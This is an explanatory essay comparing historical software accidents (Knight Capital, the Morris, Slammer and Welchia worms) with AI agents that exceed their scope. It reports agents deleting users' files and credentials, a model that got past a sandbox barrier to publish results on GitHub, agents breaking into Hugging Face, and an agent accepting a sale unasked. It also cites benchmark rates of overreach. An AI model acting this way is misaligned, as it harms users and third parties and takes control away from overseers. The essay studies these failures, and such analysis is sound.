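# Capable software that exceeded its limits: the Morris worm, Stuxnet, Knight Capital, NotPetya and what they suggest about AI agents

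## What it means for software to exceed its scope

Software exceeds its scope when it touches systems, takes actions or uses sums of money that its task did not call for. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, received 212 small orders from customers. It made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. Each trade was of a kind that the program existed to make, but the program did not stop making them.

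Since at least the early 1980s, skilfully made code has caused accidents by doing far more than its job required. Recent cases include AI systems that deleted their own users' databases or broke into other companies' computers. The cases differ in kind. Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, spread to many machines elsewhere but did little direct harm there. NotPetya, which crippled companies around the world in 2017, may have spread just as its makers intended. All the cases are still relevant to how large an accident to expect from a capable system that is bad at telling where its task ends.

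### Scope, reach and limits

A program's *scope* is the systems, actions and amounts that somebody intended it to involve. Its *reach* is the systems, organisations or sums it actually affected. Knight's program had a scope of 212 orders and a reach of several billion dollars' worth of unwanted shares.

The scope of a trading program or an AI agent is set by the person or firm that put it to work. For a malicious program, the maker has to be the one who sets the scope, since the victims permitted nothing. A destructive program can therefore spread around the world and stay within its scope, if its makers wanted it to spread that far. Whether NotPetya exceeded its scope depends on what its makers intended, and outsiders have only part of the evidence about that.

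Software can exceed its scope without doing damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a woman who asks an AI agent to go through her work inbox and suggest messages she could archive or delete. By the time the agent returns its suggestions, it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The deleted emails turn out to be promotions, so she has lost nothing, but the agent still did something she hadn't asked for. Published accident records contain few such cases because people mostly report the oversteps that cause harm.

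Two kinds of limit can keep a program's reach within its scope. A *built-in limit* is a rule inside the software that restricts where it goes, what it does or when it stops. An *outside limit* is a restriction from outside the software, such as a spending cap, a permission or a network barrier. Knight nominally had both. A counter in the program was supposed to halt trades once a customer's order was full, but programmers had moved the counter years earlier and had not retested the code that relied on it. The firm had also put a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The SEC found that the monitoring screen did not display account limits, so whoever watched it had to know them already.

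The same gap can occur in everyday transactions. Muse, Meta's AI agent, accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*. Robb had unknowingly switched off an outside limit by choosing "Always" when the agent requested permission. He thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer.

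### Three ways of going too far

Software can exceed its scope by spreading to systems nobody chose, by repeating a permitted action without end, or by using a method the task did not allow.

The main kind of software that spreads is the *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. A worm is complete in itself, whereas a virus attaches itself to another program or file and hides there until something activates it, according to one of the definitions in *virus*, from NIST, the American standards institute. To enter the next machine, a worm commonly relies on an *exploit*, a technique or piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, such as one that makes a computer run a stranger's message as if it were a command from its owner. The *payload* is the part of a malicious program that does its intended work, which might be encrypting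 files for ransom or wrecking a machine, as distinct from the part that spreads it. The two parts are separable, and *Computer worms*, from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, describes hybrids that join a worm's method of spreading to ransomware or spyware.

A worm can do serious harm without a payload. According to one definition in the IADC Lexicon's glossary entry *Worm*, a worm may use up computing resources destructively, so the copying alone can overwhelm a machine or a network. A worm's author normally chooses how it finds new machines, but not which machines it finds. Under favourable conditions, one released copy can infect thousands of them within minutes, as IEEE notes.

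Software can exceed its scope by repeating a permitted action too many times. At Knight, each trade would have passed an inspection, but there were too many of them. A check on whether an action is permitted will pass the four-millionth instance as readily as the first. To catch this kind of failure, somebody has to compare what goes into a system with what comes out of it, and the SEC named that comparison as a control that Knight lacked.

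Software can choose a forbidden means only if it can choose how to do its task. An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line (a window for typed instructions to a computer), a browser or an account. A person states a goal in ordinary language. The model proposes an action, and a surrounding program performs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model treats the task as done. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses a school holiday to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot writes a plan for the week, while an agent books the day camps and the zoo trip.

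A goal can usually be reached in more ways than the person who set it has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts one instance. The model had been told to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service, but the project's own written rules called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the project's rules, got past a barrier against outside access and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up on that part of the job. The newer model's greater persistence, which is desirable in long tasks, made the overstep possible.

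The barrier belonged to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which people run software to keep it from affecting anything outside. Sandboxes let researchers watch a program fail, correct it and try again without harming anyone else. Like any outside limit, a sandbox can have a hole or be set up wrongly. Both happened in 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI's agents worked their way around restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their own incidents to misconfigured test environments with a live internet connection.

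Among the best-known cases, the Morris worm of 1988, the Slammer worm of 2003 and Stuxnet are examples of spreading. NotPetya is too, if it spread more than its makers wanted. Knight Capital is an example of repetition, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face are an example of using a forbidden means. The faulty update that the security firm CrowdStrike sent out in 2024 does not fit any of these categories well. It went to the computers it was meant for and crashed them at the same time. This is a *correlated failure*, in which many copies or users of the same system fail at once from one cause, and it can make an accident large even when nothing spreads.

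### Whose judgement failed

*Judgement about scope* is the ability to tell which actions a task permits when nobody has listed them. Conventional software lacks this ability. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* describes its possible responses as "enumerable, finite, and bounded", even where there are far too many to test. When such a program exceeds its scope, somebody either wrote a rule that caused this or left out a rule that would have prevented it. The SEC accordingly faulted Knight less for its code than for having no second technician check the installation, no procedure for halting the system when it behaved strangely, and no emergency guidance for staff.

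An AI agent makes some of these decisions itself while it carries out the task. In a simple case from *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a programmer tells a coding agent which collection of code to work on and expects it, without saying so, to leave the company's live database alone. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overeager Coding Agents* that users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. In their example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two are ordinary project files, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products in the example destroyed the backup.

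Many oversteps look like helpfulness. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an agent that phones an airport without being asked, and another that reads a user's bank activity to help budget for a trip. A good human personal assistant might do either for an employer who welcomed it. Because permission depends on the employer's preferences, it is hard to write as a general rule.

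How often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use is unknown. Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented incidents and ran them on four models, in several configurations. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The tasks were built around pressures already known to make agents overstep, so this rate is a poor guide to how often an average user will meet the problem. Across the configurations, the rate of finishing tasks showed no correlation with the rate of overstepping. In matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. If this holds outside the laboratory, the size of an accident depends less on the agent's caution than on what it can access.

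Caldwell and colleagues, who work at a security company, also measured skill and restraint separately. They tested eight models on 30 security-testing tasks that no agent could complete without breaking the stated rules. The models followed the rules in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, and models of nearly equal skill differed widely in how often they did so. Because the tasks left no permitted way to succeed, the authors treat the violation rates as an upper bound.

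People still make a large share of the decisions, including which tools and accounts an agent gets and whether it has to stop and ask. Qu and colleagues ran one model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, inside different agent products on the same 500 scenarios. The model overstepped in 1.1% of completed runs inside OpenHands, which pauses to ask before it continues, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code, with looser permissions. Stating the limits in the request also helps, though how much is uncertain. In a small paired set, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in 17.1% of tasks when the request didn't state the limits and in none when it did. In the main benchmark, whose tasks vary in many other respects, the difference was 2.6 percentage points.

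An agent can also misjudge its scope by asking permission too often, and one that asked about everything would be safe but useless. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' reports of agent failures, counts 81 complaints (1.2%) about needless requests for permission, 276 (4.2%) about agents that took a consequential step without asking, and 498 (7.5%) about agents that went beyond the task. People who post complaints are not a random sample of users, but the imbalance is at least in the direction we would expect from the experiments.

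### Questions to put to every case

A worm, a trading router and an AI agent have little in common as machinery. Eight questions make their accidents comparable.

1. What did the makers or users intend? Without an answer there is no scope to hold the reach against. A firm can usually produce a specification. For malicious code investigators have to infer the purpose, largely from the code itself, and for an agent the evidence may be a single sentence that a user typed in a hurry.
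2. What limit existed, built-in or outside?
3. Why did it fail? Knight's counter no longer worked where it was needed, and its $2 million limit worked but controlled nothing. Robb's permission was too broad. OpenAI's barrier had a hole. Each calls for a different repair.
4. How fast did the harm grow? Knight's program averaged roughly 1,500 trades a second. A worm can start far more slowly and overtake any such rate, because every copy makes further copies: a population that doubles each minute passes a thousand in ten minutes and a million in twenty, until it runs short of machines to infect or of network capacity.
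5. How long did it take for someone to notice?
6. How long did it take to stop? The *time to stop* runs from the first harmful action to the last, and noticing may shorten it very little. Senior staff at Knight saw the strange position building up as the market opened, and the orders kept going out while technicians looked for the cause.
7. What could people undo afterwards? An archived email goes back to the inbox with a click. The only copy of a password does not come back, and neither does an address once a stranger has read it.
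8. Who paid? Knight bore most of its own loss, though its trades moved prices, and some other traders got a worse deal than they would have had (others got a better one). When an agent tests the security of live systems, the cost of one out-of-bounds action falls on a third party and not on the agent's developer, as Caldwell and colleagues observe. The answer also affects how well anyone knows the size of the damage, since one firm with audited accounts leaves a figure behind it, and thousands of scattered victims leave an estimate.

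## 1982–1988: the Xerox worm and the Morris worm

The first programs called worms did useful work. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center had over 100 Alto computers on a local network, and many of them ran memory tests overnight because they were otherwise idle. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, described a way to spread one computation across the idle machines. Their worm consisted of segments, one to a machine, and each segment stored the number of machines the whole worm was meant to occupy. The segments sent each other regular status reports. When one stopped reporting, the others found a free machine, copied the program to it and carried on.

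Shoch and Hupp built limits into the worms. A segment could not take over a machine that was running something else. It had to find an idle machine and send it a request to restart and load the program over the network. The worms also had no code for writing to a local disk, so they could not damage a disk that a user had left in the drive.

One night the researchers left a small worm running as a test, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. A restarted machine would run its memory test briefly, load the worm and crash again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that every new segment failed as it started. Because the worm was then still short of a segment, the surviving segments tried the next machine. The size limit didn't prevent this because it applied only to segments running at the same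 time, so a worm meant for a handful of machines could crash a hundred, one after another.

Some of the computers were in locked rooms, and nobody could tell which machines were still running a segment. The researchers had built in an emergency stop, a message that made every segment on the network stop running. It worked at once, but it left 100 dead machines around the building that had to be restarted by hand.

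They later added a separate "worm watcher" program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a set size. Even a worm that was working correctly could exceed its intended size. If a cable fault separated the segments of a two-segment worm, each would treat the other as lost and start a replacement, leaving two worms when the connection came back. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

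### A worm meant to go unnoticed

The worm that Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988 had no emergency stop, and nobody was monitoring how many machines it was running on. Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, he wanted to show that computer network security was inadequate, and he intended the program to spread widely, use little of each computer's time and attract no attention.

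Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, report that Cornell's mail logs show a test or launch there just after 5 p.m. Eastern time, so there is some dispute about which machine was first. Eichin and Rochlis were on the MIT team that analyzed the program that week. They called it a virus, though most people have since called it a worm.

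The Morris worm had four ways into a computer. Two were mistakes in programs that accepted messages from strangers. A mail program's testing mode would carry out commands, and a directory program called finger overflowed when it received too long a line of text. The third was a feature that let users of one machine work on another without a password. The fourth was guessing passwords. The worm tried the user's own name first, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the dictionary stored on the machine. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, mentions sites where such guesses quickly broke more than half the passwords.

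The worm could run only on Sun 3 and VAX computers using one family of the Unix operating system, so most machines on the Internet were never in danger of infection. Eichin and Rochlis point this out in arguing for a wider variety of systems. This incompatibility was probably the strongest limit on the worm's reach, though nobody had intended it as one. A small starter program that fetched the rest of the worm could still run on several other makes of computer, and it slowed them down too.

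Spafford, writing before the trial, found no code in the Morris worm to deliberately damage a system or to halt the spread. All the harm came from the worm copying itself, especially onto machines that were already infected.

### One copy in seven

Morris knew that infecting a computer repeatedly would expose the worm and could bring the computer to a halt, so he had the worm check for an existing copy. He also added an exception to this check. The court and the people who analyzed the code describe the exception differently.

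According to the court, Morris designed the worm to check whether a computer already had a copy and to copy itself there only if the response was "no". But he worried that other programmers would stop the worm by making their computers falsely respond "yes", so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response.

Each new copy of the worm started running on a machine before it checked for an older one. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which would quit. But Eichin and Rochlis found that each new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check altogether. Spafford calls such copies "immortal" because they never checked for other worms again and so never took part in the exchange.

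The code analyses are the better guide to what the program did. They show that the worm made the exception at random, not by counting "yes" answers, and did so before any answer had come back, even on a machine with no other worm. The accounts agree on the exception's purpose and its average effect. Spafford, who had only the code to go on, suggested that it might be there to defeat a decoy, and the court gave the same explanation after the trial. In both versions, about one attempt in seven on an occupied machine leaves an extra copy behind.

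The check often failed in the other six cases too. If several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other, none of them found an older one. One copy then began listening for newcomers, and the rest kept running, out of reach of any later check. On a slow machine the exchange of numbers could time out, and then the newcomer stayed. As copies built up they slowed the machine further, so it got rid of fewer of them. Even a copy that lost the draw collected its lists of targets and users and made a round of password guesses before it quit.

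Spafford thought the one-in-seven exception was likely the main reason machines became overloaded. Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the faulty check. Neither paper measures how much each factor contributed, but the exception alone would eventually have caused trouble.

### A toy model of the rule

The following is a toy model, not a reconstruction of that night. Suppose the worm has already entered every machine it can, and each copy tries an occupied machine once per round. Each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of adding a copy; otherwise the check works and the number of copies stays the same. The average number of copies per machine is therefore multiplied by 8/7 each round, reaching (8/7)^*t* after *t* rounds if each machine starts with one copy.

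| Rounds | No check at all | Exception one time in 7 | Exception one time in 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 14 | 1.3 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 209 | 1.8 |

With the rule, the number of copies doubled about every five rounds instead of every round. But growth at a fixed percentage has no limit, so a more cautious ratio would only have delayed the problem. Orman (2003) notes in *The Morris Worm* that the worm was meant to limit the rate of reinfection on each machine but not the total number. To cap the total, Morris would have needed a different kind of rule, such as a maximum number of copies per machine or a date on which they all quit.

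Morris had another safeguard in mind, which was that shutting down a computer killed the worm on it. The Second Circuit noted that computers were typically shut down every week or two. If a round in the model lasts a day, a machine collects between two and seven copies before its next shutdown, which its users might never notice. If a round lasts ten minutes, the machine has 14 copies in under three and a half hours. The court found that Morris had underestimated how often the worm would return to the same computer, and his ratio might have been tolerable at the pace he expected.

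The model leaves out several things that affected the number of copies. A real copy marked the machines it had infected and left them alone for up to 12 hours, and overloaded machines slowed down or crashed, both of which kept the number down. The timing faults raised it, and Orman says a hundred or more copies could be running on a single machine.

### Thirty-six hours

Two staff members at the University of California, Berkeley, spotted the worm shortly after 10 p.m. because a machine connecting the campus to the Internet was unusually busy. By 11:40 their group had worked out two of the ways it got into computers. People at the MIT Media Lab noticed it at about the same time but took it for a runaway local program. They killed the odd processes and went out for dinner and ice cream before realising what they were dealing with.

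The worm reached the University of Utah at 11:49 p.m. Within an hour, 100 processes were waiting for a turn on the machine there, when fewer than ten was normal. Princeton's main computer crashed soon after midnight.

The first warning, "We are under attack," went out to an Internet mailing list at about 2:30 a.m. on Thursday. At 3:34, Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris's at Harvard, anonymously sent another with three steps for stopping the worm. Morris had telephoned him after seeing what was happening. Just before six, Keith Bostic at Berkeley sent a repair for the mail program. He also advised people to rename the tools that the worm used to assemble itself on a new machine, which worked against every way in, including those that nobody had found yet.

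At Purdue University, Spafford's computers were so overloaded by 7:30 that he couldn't read Bostic's message. He blamed a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. He got the message at 8:18 and forwarded it to more than 30 other administrators, most of whom had heard nothing until then. At about the same time, Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out how the worm was using the finger program, but his e-mail about it went unread for more than 12 hours. That afternoon the worm reinfected Purdue machines that had a repaired mail program. According to Spafford, people at Berkeley and MIT had known since the night before that the mail repair was not enough, but had not told everyone else.

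By Thursday evening Purdue had found a simple way to block infection, and Berkeley was sending out fixes for the remaining flaws, though one batch arrived corrupted. The MIT team finished reconstructing the program at five on Friday morning, a day and a half after its release. Most machines were back on the Internet by the following Tuesday. Stopping the worm completely took longer. Monitors were still recording infection attempts in early December, apparently from copies that nobody had removed.

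Many sites reacted to the first news by turning off their mail. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. The worm could still infect those sites by other routes, and they could no longer receive messages explaining how to stop it. Mail in 1988 travelled from site to site, so a site that turned off its mail also cut off others further along the route. Spafford's message of 8:18 on Thursday morning did not reach the University of Maryland until nine that evening.

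Sudduth's warning reached one MIT system at 5:59 on Saturday morning, about 50 hours after he sent it, according to the record of its route that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce. The court blamed the delay on a clogged network, but Eichin and Rochlis think it more likely happened because a major mail relay was offline for most of the crisis.

Eichin and Rochlis list complete disconnection as a simple and very effective defense against the worm, though an inconvenient one. The Media Lab cut itself off entirely because the worm was interfering with people's work and the loss of the network hardly mattered. Disconnection mostly hurt everyone else, who lost both a relay and whatever the disconnected people might have found out. MIT as a whole and Berkeley stayed connected throughout, which let their teams exchange reconstructions of the code in the middle of the night.

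### Six thousand machines

Almost every account of the worm says that it infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the Internet. The figure comes from Thursday evening, when a Boston television crew visited MIT. Two officials there told the crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers, a number from a conference talk the month before, and that about 10% of the 2,000 at MIT had the worm. Eichin and Rochlis, who were close to these events, write that the infection rate "was a pure guess, but seemed reasonable at the time". Some reporters explained that they had applied MIT's percentage to the whole Internet, but others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

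Even a careful count at MIT would have been a poor basis for that estimate, because infection rates varied so much between sites. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts in 12 hours but had no vulnerable machines. At one centre of the research institute SRI, staff shut down over 120 machines and found between a third and a half of them infected. According to a message from Stanford, the worm had got into most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If so, Stanford alone accounted for more than a fifth of the supposed total.

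The experts' later estimates don't settle how many machines were infected. Spafford at first put the share at less than 5%, which would be fewer than 3,000 machines. Fifteen years after the worm, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, he gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000, citing only "some estimates". Orman puts the share at 5% or more. The evidence supports little more precision than "a few thousand".

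The cost is even less certain. The court gives a range of $200 to more than $53,000 for each affected site. Exabeam's *Morris Worm*, an article from a security company, attributes an estimate of the total, between $100,000 and $10 million, to the US General Accounting Office. The lower figure is hard to believe, because two sites at the top of the court's range would together exceed it. Much of the expense must have been working time, which few institutions would have recorded separately, and the sites had to bear the expense themselves.

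### Intent, punishment and CERT

According to Spafford, a Cornell commission that reported in February 1989 named Morris as the worm's author, called his conduct unethical and contrary to the standards of the profession, and said he should have known from past experience that it was wrong. These findings don't establish that he wanted the computers to stop, but Spafford was unwilling to give him the benefit of the doubt on that point. Spafford took the lack of destructive code as a sign that Morris had not set out to destroy data, but thought he might have meant to clog the Internet, and saw hints of something worse in the code comments the commission had quoted. The commission recommended a penalty that would not ruin Morris's career, and Cornell suspended him for at least a year.

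A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorization and thereby cause a loss of $1,000 or more. He appealed, arguing that the government should have had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. The Second Circuit ruled that intent to access the computers without authorization was enough. The 1984 version of the law had stated a mental requirement for both the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress stated it only for the access, and the judges took the change to be deliberate.

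Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded his authorization, since he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and was entitled to send mail to other computers on the network. The court replied that instead of sending mail, he had used a hole in the mail program to get into computers where he had no account, and had designed the worm to keep doing so. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the cost of his supervision. After this ruling, a person who released a worm on purpose could be guilty of a federal crime even if its effects went far beyond what they intended.

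The worm's other lasting consequence was a new institution. On 8 November about 50 people from around the country met officials of the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, to review what had happened. They concluded that the response had been quick almost entirely because the right people already knew one another, and they recommended a permanent crisis centre, but nobody set one up at that point. On 29 November an intruder broke into a machine on the military's network, and the authorities cut that network's links to the Arpanet, the neighbouring research network. Two days of rumour followed, which the Defense Communications Agency made worse by describing the disconnection as a test.

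This second incident, coming so soon after the worm, prompted the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to found the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT was the first organisation of its kind. Its job was to coordinate the response to security emergencies, but only on the Arpanet and the military network. Its staff hoped that the Internet's other networks would start their own teams. Spafford doubted that this would be enough for the next emergency, and thought that separate teams might become rivals and withhold information from each other.

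## 2003–2004: Slammer, Welchia and a worst-case estimate

The morning after the Morris worm's release, administrators could still protect machines it had not yet reached. CERT needed that kind of time to warn people. *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (Paxson, 2005) says that no worm matched the Morris worm's scale for 13 years. Then, in July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in a day. The number of infected machines took about 37 minutes to double, so an early warning could still help.

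Slammer, also known as Sapphire, spread too fast for a warning. It began infecting machines shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, and within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). It got in through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier, but at least 75,000 machines still lacked it.

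### One packet, no reply

Code Red had to open a connection to each potential victim, which meant sending a request and waiting for a reply. It made many attempts at once, but each spent most of its time waiting. Slammer didn't have to wait, because its 376 bytes fitted into a single packet, the unit in which the Internet carries data, and the flaw it exploited let that one packet take over a machine. Each copy sent itself to one random address after another, often limited only by the capacity of the machine's Internet connection. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 packets a second, and the average in the early phase was about 4,000.

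The same team's preliminary report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), put the doubling time in the first minute at 8.5 seconds, give or take one second. At that rate, a worm that started on one machine would have infected 2^(*t*/8.5) machines after *t* seconds.

That formula soon fails, because the worm runs short of new machines. Once half the vulnerable machines are infected, half of the packets that reach a vulnerable machine reach one that already has the worm. If there are *N* vulnerable machines, and the growth rate falls in proportion to the share still uninfected, the number infected is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × 2^(−*t*/8.5)). This is a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens out. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), by Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, had already modelled Code Red's spread and predicted much faster worms. The table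 compares the two formulas for 75,000 vulnerable machines.

| Time since release | Doubling without limit | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 133 | 133 |
| 2 minutes | about 18,000 | about 14,000 |
| 2½ minutes | about 205,000 | about 55,000 |
| 3 minutes | about 2.4 million | about 73,000 |

The timings are approximate. The team estimated that each copy infected about seven machines a minute, or one roughly every 8.5 seconds, and used that interval as the doubling time. But newly infected machines start infecting others straight away, so the rate implies a doubling time nearer six seconds, which would bring every stage of the curve forward.

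Congestion also slowed the real worm. At the early average of 4,000 packets a second, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million packets a second. The actual total levelled off at about 55 million after roughly three minutes, because the copies were competing for the same links and some networks had collapsed. One set of measurements follows the logistic curve closely up to that point and then abruptly flattens. Nobody had designed this limit, and it slowed the worm only by making the network unusable for everyone else too.

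The worm's author had also limited it by accident. Because of mistakes in the code for choosing addresses, each copy cycled through a list much shorter than the whole Internet. But copies started from different points, so together they still covered all of it. As with the size limit on the Xerox worm, restricting what was running at one moment did little to restrict the total. The mistakes mainly hampered the researchers, because many copies never sent a packet to the addresses the researchers were monitoring. Their count of 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour is therefore a minimum.

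### Damage without a payload

Slammer had no payload and did harm only by sending copies of itself. The San Diego Supercomputer Center quoted Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, as saying that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

A single infected server could send more data than its organisation's Internet link could carry, cutting off every other computer at the site. The traffic also crashed some of the equipment that directs data around a network. Moore and colleagues blame the combination of data volume, the number of packets and the number of different destinations, which probably used up the equipment's memory or processing power. Several switches in Berkeley's computer science department failed this way.

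The worm disrupted services used by people who had never heard of SQL Server. Emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network stopped working. Airlines cancelled flights, and the worm interfered with elections. Moore and colleagues don't estimate the cost of these disruptions. They report that most of the companies running the Internet's main long-distance links seemed to stay stable, so the worst damage was at the edges of the network.

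Within an hour many sites were blocking the kind of packet that Slammer used. This freed up their networks but did nothing to limit the spread, since almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Slammer was unusually easy to block, because hardly any important traffic used the same port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic). If it had spread through the port that carries web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could act in time. They also noted that if Slammer had stopped sending packets after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack.

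Speed also weakened the protection that software diversity had provided. Most machines were safe from the Morris worm because they ran incompatible systems. Attackers had also generally ignored software with fewer than about 20,000 users on the Internet, because a random search would rarely find a machine running it. A worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population that small in under an hour.

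Nobody has found out who wrote Slammer or where it started, so its intended scope is unknown. The code is equally consistent with an experiment that its author expected to stay small and an attempt to clog the Internet.

### Welchia, the worm that installed a patch

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through another flaw in Windows. On Bugtraq, a mailing list for security specialists, someone asked whether it was possible to write a worm that repaired machines instead. One of the first people to reply warned that this would break several laws. Shortly afterwards somebody released Welchia, also called Nachi. Bransfield (2003), in *The Welchia Worm*, wonders whether the exchange gave Welchia's author the idea.

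Welchia usually entered through the same flaw as Blaster, but could also use one in Microsoft's web server. Once inside, it deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch for the first flaw, tried to install it and restarted the computer. It was designed to run only one copy of itself per machine and to delete itself on 1 January 2004.

Much of this worked as intended, though not on every machine. According to Microsoft, Welchia didn't properly check which updates a computer already had, so in some cases it installed the patch incorrectly. Those computers stayed vulnerable, and the faulty installation could block a later, correct one. Welchia also left a channel open on each machine to listen for further instructions.

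The larger problem was how Welchia looked for machines. It sent a ping, a short message that checks whether a computer is there, to each of about 65,000 addresses in a block around its own. A single ping is harmless, but every infected machine was sending them in rapid succession to every address in its block, including those of computers that needed no repair. *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003) reported that the security firm Symantec was seeing "severe disruptions" inside large companies. Welchia was supposed to clean up after Blaster, but the congestion it caused kept administrators from doing that themselves.

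Bransfield saw this happen at a government organisation where he worked as a contractor. One evening the firewall, the machine that controls traffic in and out of the network, slowed down for no obvious reason. He eventually traced the trouble to a laptop that a senior engineer had just brought back from a business trip. The engineer had permission to send pings through the firewall, so the laptop's pings didn't appear in its log of blocked traffic. Bransfield unplugged the laptop around midnight and believed he had contained the worm. The next morning he found at least two more infected machines, and a colleague then found another six. The staff shut down every workstation and file server in the operations centre and repaired them from CDs. The centre was down for about four hours and a connected office for about ten.

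The best-known victim was the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which then had nearly 100,000 users. Welchia hit its unclassified part at 3:05 p.m. on Monday 18 August, according to a Navy spokeswoman quoted by IT World Canada. By Wednesday morning the Navy had contained it. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reported that some sites had to wait for a technician to visit because the patch could not reach them over the network, but that about 95% of the network was working again by Friday.

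Accounts differ on how badly the network was affected. Weaver (2003), in a message to Bugtraq, cited a press report that three quarters of it had been unusable. *Navy command engages info warfare campaign* puts the share at about two thirds of the computers. EDS, the contractor that ran the network, mentioned only "intermittent problems" in connecting to outside networks, as French (2003) reported in *Virus hits Navy Marine Corps Intranet*. EDS had an obvious reason to play the incident down, but the accounts may partly be describing the same problem in different ways, since a computer that has lost its outside connection can still run its own programs.

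Earlier that month a Navy spokesperson had said Blaster had not affected any system on the new network. If that was right, Welchia disrupted tens of thousands of computers while searching for a worm that was not on the network. Weaver called the episode the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

Welchia's expiry rule didn't prevent this, because the date was more than four months after its release and the Navy's network had slowed severely within a day. The duplicate check didn't help either, because one copy per machine was enough to overload the network. The author would have had to limit the pings, for instance by making each copy pause between them or slow down when the network did. The author may never have seen the problem, because it appears only when many copies run on a network that other people are using, while a single computer is enough to test whether a program deletes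 Blaster.

On 12 February 2004, after the first version's expiry date, a new version of Welchia appeared that removed a worm called Mydoom and installed more patches. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) predicted that some people would praise it as another "good worm", and called that praise misplaced. The original Mydoom was due to stop spreading that day anyway, because its author had given it an end date.

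### A fifty-billion-dollar worm

Moore and colleagues wrote that Slammer would have been far worse with a malicious payload, a more widespread flaw or a more popular service to attack. Two of those colleagues, Weaver and Vern Paxson, tried to estimate the damage from such a worm in *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), to give society some idea of how much to spend on defences. They estimated that an attack on the United States would cost $50 billion, according to Bekker's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004).

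The imagined worm would spread through common Windows services. Bradner (2004) wrote in a column that it could infect as many as 50 million computers, far faster than antivirus companies could react. It would use different attacks on different manufacturers' systems. It would not destroy an infected laptop until the owner had reconnected it to a network, perhaps one behind a company firewall. Welchia had got into Bransfield's organisation by the same route a year earlier, though it had no such delay built in.

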